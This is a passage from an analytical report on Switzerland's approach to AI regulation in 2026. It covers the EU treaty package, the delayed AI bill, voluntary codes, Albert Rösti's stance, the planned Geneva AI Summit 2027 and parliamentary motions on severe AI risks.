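The postponement gives Switzerland an extra year, and the package of treaties has made progress. Switzerland and the EU signed it on 2 March 2026. The updated recognition agreement will take effect only with the rest of the package (MedTech Europe, *EU–Switzerland relations*, 2026). The Council of States approved everything except the electricity agreement on 1 October (Manser, *Ständerat heisst alle Bundesbeschlüsse des EU-Pakets gut*, 2026). Three weeks later, the National Council's lead committee was still examining the package but had taken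 favourable first votes (Moneycab, *Nationalratskommission sendet erste Signale für Bilaterale III aus*, 2026). The European Parliament approved the package on 25 November by 584 votes to 13, with 60 abstentions (APA-OTS, *Lopatka*, 2026).

Even then, the agreement would not cover AI automatically. Switzerland would need rules that achieve the same result as the relevant EU legislation, though the wording could differ. A new EU act becomes binding on Switzerland only after the normal Swiss approval procedure, according to the FDFA's *Content of the package Switzerland-EU (Bilaterals III)*. The joint Swiss-EU committee would have to agree by consensus to any separate chapter on AI, under the amending text published by the Council of the EU.

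The trade problem is therefore a reason to adapt Swiss product law in time, but only a weak reason to have passed a general AI law in 2025. Switzerland could amend its rules on lifts and toys without regulating hiring software, which is outside the 12 sectors. However, OFCOM thought a single law would probably be the more sensible way to introduce the AI Act's whole system. With sectoral changes, the authorities would have to make sure that the EU accepts their separate rules, taken together, as equivalent.

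### The argument over gaps

The companies and associations that spoke to the administration were generally critical of adopting the whole AI Act. Economiesuisse, the umbrella organisation of Swiss business, rejected AI legislation on the EU model. Others feared bureaucracy and wanted to see how EU member states would apply the Act first. Many also asked the government to avoid a "Swiss finish", meaning rules that differ from the EU's or go further. This request is hard to reconcile with a separate Swiss approach, because a company active in both markets has to follow two sets of rules wherever they differ.

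The EU's delays have strengthened the case for waiting. The legal scholar Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments mainly gave the EU more time. If Switzerland had copied the Act in 2025, it might have had to amend its law before the main duties applied. However, the missing standards show that the EU was not ready to apply its rules on time, but they don't show that the rules are too strict.

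On the other side, AlgorithmWatch, which studies automated decision-making, published an appeal in 2024 in which a broad coalition warned that AI can discriminate and called on the Federal Council to act. Of the 41 federal agencies that answered OFCOM's survey, a majority also considered a purely sectoral approach insufficient, and 80 per cent were open to an overarching one. They pointed out that sectoral laws would not all be ready on time and might contradict each other, and that common rules would make better use of staff and expertise. Their view carries some weight because they include the agencies that would have to write the sectoral laws.

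Supporters of the decision can reply that the Federal Council did not choose a purely sectoral approach but also rejected carrying on as before, and that its general rules could deal with problems the agencies have in common. Job applicants in the EU are also not much better off for now, since the high-risk rules for hiring software do not apply until December 2027. Swiss applicants, however, do not have even a future date set in law for such rules.

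The fear of gaps is therefore reasonable, but a Swiss AI Act is not the only way to close them. Whether the general rules will cover private employers and partly automated decisions matters more to the rejected job applicant. Ratification alone would not help, because the treaty does not bind private parties directly or give individuals claims against them (Bär & Karrer, *No Swiss AI Act*, 2025). The applicant will gain only the new rights that Parliament writes into Swiss law.

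## What has come of the decision, and who wants more?

Almost two years after the Federal Council's decision, Switzerland has no new AI rules and no public draft of the bill. OFCOM now expects the consultation in spring 2027. As non-binding measures, it has published a survey of federal agencies' AI measures and a guide for companies that want to write their own AI code. Albert Rösti supports international AI rules but wants them to be as lean as possible. Switzerland will host a global AI summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, and members of Parliament from all parties want it to focus on global AI risks. The Federal Council opposes a motion that would oblige it to seek a binding treaty on the most severe of these risks.

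### The bill

The bill will cover transparency, data protection, non-discrimination, supervision and risk assessment, according to OFCOM's status page of 28 October 2026. These subjects match several gaps that the FOJ found in Swiss law. The list does not mention legal remedies, another of those gaps, though the draft may deal with them under another heading. Without them, people might learn that an AI system was used in deciding their case but have no better way to challenge the result than they do now.

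It is also unclear which of the rules will apply in every sector. In February 2025 the Federal Council gave data protection as its example of a subject for cross-sector rules. Swiss IT Magazine's *Bund zeigt Zwischenstand der KI-Regulierung* (2026) adds transparency and non-discrimination.

Burkhalter points out in *Rechtliche Aspekte von KI* that the AI Convention primarily covers state bodies. A bill could therefore set general rules on all five subjects and still change little for most private employers.

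The FOJ began collecting ideas in 2025. On 27 October it held a participatory working day on how to put the treaty into Swiss law. A month later, its unit for legislative projects issued a 76-page summary, *Comment mettre en œuvre la convention du Conseil de l'Europe sur l'IA* (2025).

The FDJP was originally to prepare a draft for consultation by the end of 2026. OFCOM's page gives the spring date but no reason for the change. The delay may be small, because the Federal Council has to approve a draft before opening the consultation. If the FOJ finished its text in December, the public might still not see it until March.

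The consultation may still be running during the Geneva summit. Switzerland would then host the world's governments with an AI law drafted but not in force. The Parliament elected in October 2027 will probably debate the bill, and a popular vote could follow. The new rules are therefore unlikely to apply before 2029, though this is a rough estimate.

### The non-binding measures

The Swiss government's main argument for voluntary measures is that they are faster. Legislation usually takes several years, whereas an industry can agree on a code much sooner. This argument appears in *Digital Switzerland Advisory Board* (2026), a government press release on a meeting of 10 February 2026.

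The advisory board meets several times a year and brings together members of the Federal Council and people from business, politics, academia and civil society. The participants change from meeting to meeting. Rösti chaired the February meeting, which Federal Chancellor Viktor Rossi also attended. Participants discussed how voluntary commitments, codes of ethics and standards could help implement the AI Convention. They also heard ideas on self-regulation from the media and energy industries, which both fall under Rösti's department.

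According to the press release, the participants broadly welcomed the combination of a law and voluntary measures. This is weak evidence of wider support, because the government organised the meeting and wrote the account of it. The release does not announce a finished code for either industry.

The Federal Council took note of OFCOM's first results on 28 October. One is a report on current and planned measures for specific sectors, such as transport, energy, health and the media. OFCOM surveyed all federal agencies for it. Inside IT's *So will der Bund den Umgang mit KI regeln* (2026) describes the report as a stocktaking of where authorities work with AI and where there are risks.

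The report follows OFCOM's earlier survey for the overview report. Such surveys matter more in Switzerland than in a country with a single AI law. A hospital that buys diagnostic software, for example, may have to look for rules in health, product safety and data protection law. An overview can also show whether two authorities are solving the same problem in different ways, but it does not create or change any rule.

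The other publication is a guide to writing an AI code of conduct, which OFCOM calls a toolkit for associations and businesses. It contains ready-made passages at three levels of detail and suggests a process for drawing up a commitment.

The levels let organisations choose how much they promise. A small trade association might adopt a few general sentences on transparency that all its members can accept. A large insurer might prefer detailed wording about who checks an AI system's results and when customers learn that it is in use. Detailed wording is harder to write, but outsiders can more easily tell whether the company has kept its promises.

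A company that ignores the guide faces no penalty, because nobody has to adopt a code. If a company adopts a code and then breaks it, its industry association can discipline it if the association's rules allow this. A company that advertises its code while disregarding it could also face a claim under the Unfair Competition Act, which bans misleading statements about a business. None of this gives customers a general right to demand that a company follow its code.

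OFCOM calls these publications "initial results". It still has to deliver the implementation plan for the non-binding measures. The Federal Council also wanted this plan by the end of 2026, and in late October OFCOM still described it as an aim. The guide explains how companies can make promises, and the plan should clarify which industries the government expects to make them.

### What Rösti wants

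Rösti set out his views in several speeches in 2026. At the advisory board meeting he said transparency and traceability were key to public confidence in AI. He wanted everyone involved to have room to innovate, but not at the expense of fundamental rights.

On 6 July he spoke in Geneva at the first Global Dialogue on AI governance, a United Nations meeting. He said AI governance must put people at the centre and called for a "genuinely multi-stakeholder" process, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026). Such a process should include companies, researchers and civil society alongside governments. Two days later, also in Geneva, he argued for international regulation within the leanest possible framework, *Schweiz setzt auf minimale internationale KI-Regulierung* (2026) reports.

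In a speech in Bern on 15 September, he explained why he wants international rules, saying that many open questions about AI regulation cannot be answered by one country alone (Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026)). This is especially true for a small country. Swiss law can regulate how a Swiss bank uses an American AI model, but it has little influence on how the American company trains and tests the model.

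The meaning of "lean" is less clear. The news site Watson took it to mean weak, under the headline *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung* (Schurter 2026). But a short treaty could still be demanding if, for example, it required independent tests of the most capable models. The AI Convention is closer to a long treaty that consists mostly of broad principles.

Rösti's preferences also do not decide what goes into the Swiss bill, which Beat Jans's department is drafting.

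### The Geneva AI Summit

The Geneva summit continues a series that began in the United Kingdom in 2023, and each host has chosen a different emphasis. This table's descriptions of the first four summits follow Digital Watch's *Weekly #251 AI Summit in Geneva* (2026).

| Year | Place | Emphasis |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Bletchley Park | Existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or future |
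| 2024 | Seoul | Balance between innovation and security |
| 2025 | Paris | Economy and society |
| 2026 | New Delhi | Development and inclusion |
| 2027 | Geneva | Innovation and trust |

On 25 June 2025, the Federal Council first expressed its intention to host a summit. It asked DETEC and the FDFA to start preparing and to work with India, then the next host (Swiss Federal Council, *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027*, 2025). Thomas Schneider of OFCOM presented the plan in New Delhi on 20 February 2026. In his statement, *From New Delhi to Geneva* (Schneider 2026), he said Switzerland was honoured and proud to be the next host.

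On 12 August 2026 the Federal Council decided what the summit should be about. Its motto is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and it has two themes:

- AI as a driver of innovation, prosperity and social progress
- the responsible development and use of AI

At AI for Good, an AI conference in Geneva, a speaker for the Swiss government argued that responsible innovation and technological progress reinforce each other. They often do, for instance when a hospital buys software only because someone has tested it. But they can conflict when testing a product properly means releasing it later than a competitor's.

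Rösti's speech in Bern suggests that promoting the Swiss economy is a high priority. He said the most important aim was to show that Switzerland is the best place to invest in AI projects. He expects Swiss business and research to provide most of the innovation, and the state to contribute to trust through international cooperation. He was speaking at a forum of Digitalswitzerland, an organisation that promotes digitalisation, so his audience may have influenced the emphasis. The forum was part of "Road to Geneva", the government's campaign for the many meetings before the summit. Digitalswitzerland also used the event to present early plans for a campaign on AI skills.

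DETEC's planning paper (UVEK 2026) names similar aims. A summit would demonstrate Swiss excellence in AI, for example with a language model that the two federal institutes of technology, ETH and EPFL, were training with partners. It would also strengthen Geneva at a time when the many international organisations based there are in crisis.

The government puts the cost of organising the summit at nearly 6 million francs. That is about three times the annual budget for the Chancellery's AI support measures, but Netzwoche calls it rather small for the event. Sponsors can contribute, but according to ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), their money must not influence the summit's strategic direction, official agenda or political results. The rule does not cover other things sponsors might want, such as contact with ministers.

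DETEC and the FDFA received the task jointly in 2025, but DETEC now leads the preparations, working with the FDFA, the EAER and other federal bodies. The FDFA is an obvious partner because it looks after Switzerland's relations with the international organisations in Geneva.

Fabiola Gianotti, whom the Federal Council appointed as its delegate on the same day in August, has overall charge of the preparations. Gianotti is a physicist who ran CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, from 2016 to 2025. She is to help define the summit's themes, attract high-ranking participants from Switzerland and abroad, and encourage initiatives that might result from it. According to Netzwoche's *Bundesrat bestimmt Delegierte für Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), the government values her experience of running a complex international scientific institution.

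That experience is relevant because CERN depends on many governments agreeing to fund and run it together. But Gianotti's task is to carry out the Federal Council's aims. Summits in this series have also usually ended in non-binding political declarations, so a treaty would need separate negotiations afterwards.

### Pressure from Parliament

The strongest objections to the government's plans for the summit concern the most capable AI models. On 2 October 2026, members of the National Council from all parliamentary groups called for the summit to focus on global AI risks, as Schurter reported. They included members of Rösti's own party, the right-wing Swiss People's Party. They asked the Federal Council to work actively towards minimum standards for the risks of the most capable models, and wanted Switzerland to take the lead.

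Linda de Ventura, a Social Democrat from Schaffhausen, went further with a motion called "International rules for severe AI risks", which she submitted in the autumn session with 14 co-signatories. It would instruct the Federal Council to use the summit for an international process towards a treaty on severe risks from particularly capable AI that is binding and as ambitious as possible.

In this debate, severe risks usually include AI that helps someone build a biological weapon, or AI that people can no longer control. The AI Convention does not focus on these risks. The planned Swiss bill implements that treaty, so even a strict version would not do what de Ventura wants.

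The Federal Council partly shares the motion's concern but opposes the motion, according to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (13 November 2026). Rösti's position may help explain this, since a government that wants lean international rules would not welcome an instruction to seek the most ambitious treaty possible. There is also a practical argument against the motion, because a host that announces its preferred result in advance may find it harder to bring in countries that reject binding rules.

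On the other hand, Rösti says that countries cannot answer many of these questions alone. If so, a summit is a sensible place to start, and Switzerland can draw on Schneider's experience of chairing treaty negotiations. The motion also asks only for a process, so the government could fulfil it even if other states refused to sign.

Parliament can adopt the motion despite the Federal Council's opposition, and the government has to act on any motion that both chambers adopt. In spring 2026, both chambers backed a motion that the Federal Council had wanted them to reject. It called for a sovereign digital infrastructure that the federal government would build with various partners, and the National Council's committee supported it only by a very thin majority (Netzwoche's *Nationalrat will eine souveräne Schweizer KI-Infrastruktur* (2026)).

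The National Council also wants stricter rules at home. In June 2026 it called for a law requiring AI providers to stop their models from generating sexualised deepfakes (realistic fake images, videos or recordings of people) at will, and for a body to test the models (Netzwoche's *Nationalrat fordert Massnahmen gegen sexualisierte KI-Deepfakes* (2026)). The government would have to draft such a law only if the Council of States also agreed. The demand is narrow, but unlike the non-binding measures, the law would place a duty directly on AI providers.

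A new parliamentary group on AI may influence these debates. Just under 30 of the 246 members of the two chambers have joined, and Dominik Blunschy of the Centre party is its president. Its members founded it in time for the consultation and the summit, to learn about AI from specialists before deciding on rules for it. The group plans a first event in the winter session, then two session events a year and visits to companies and institutions.

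Such groups cannot speak for Parliament or adopt anything in its name. Blunschy wants good conditions for innovation and clear limits where they are necessary, which is close to the Federal Council's position. The software company Salesforce and SwissAI, an association of AI users, support the group (Inside IT's *Parlamentarische Gruppe KI formiert sich* (2026)). Both can offer practical knowledge, but they also have an interest in how strict the rules will be.

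De Ventura's motion has much less visible support than it needs. Its 15 signatories are less than a tenth of the National Council, although members can vote for a motion they did not sign. The winter session, which began at the end of November, is the first chance for a vote after the Federal Council's reply. Both chambers would have to adopt the motion by June 2027 for it to affect the summit. If they do not, the Federal Council could still choose to put severe risks on the summit's agenda under the theme of responsible development.
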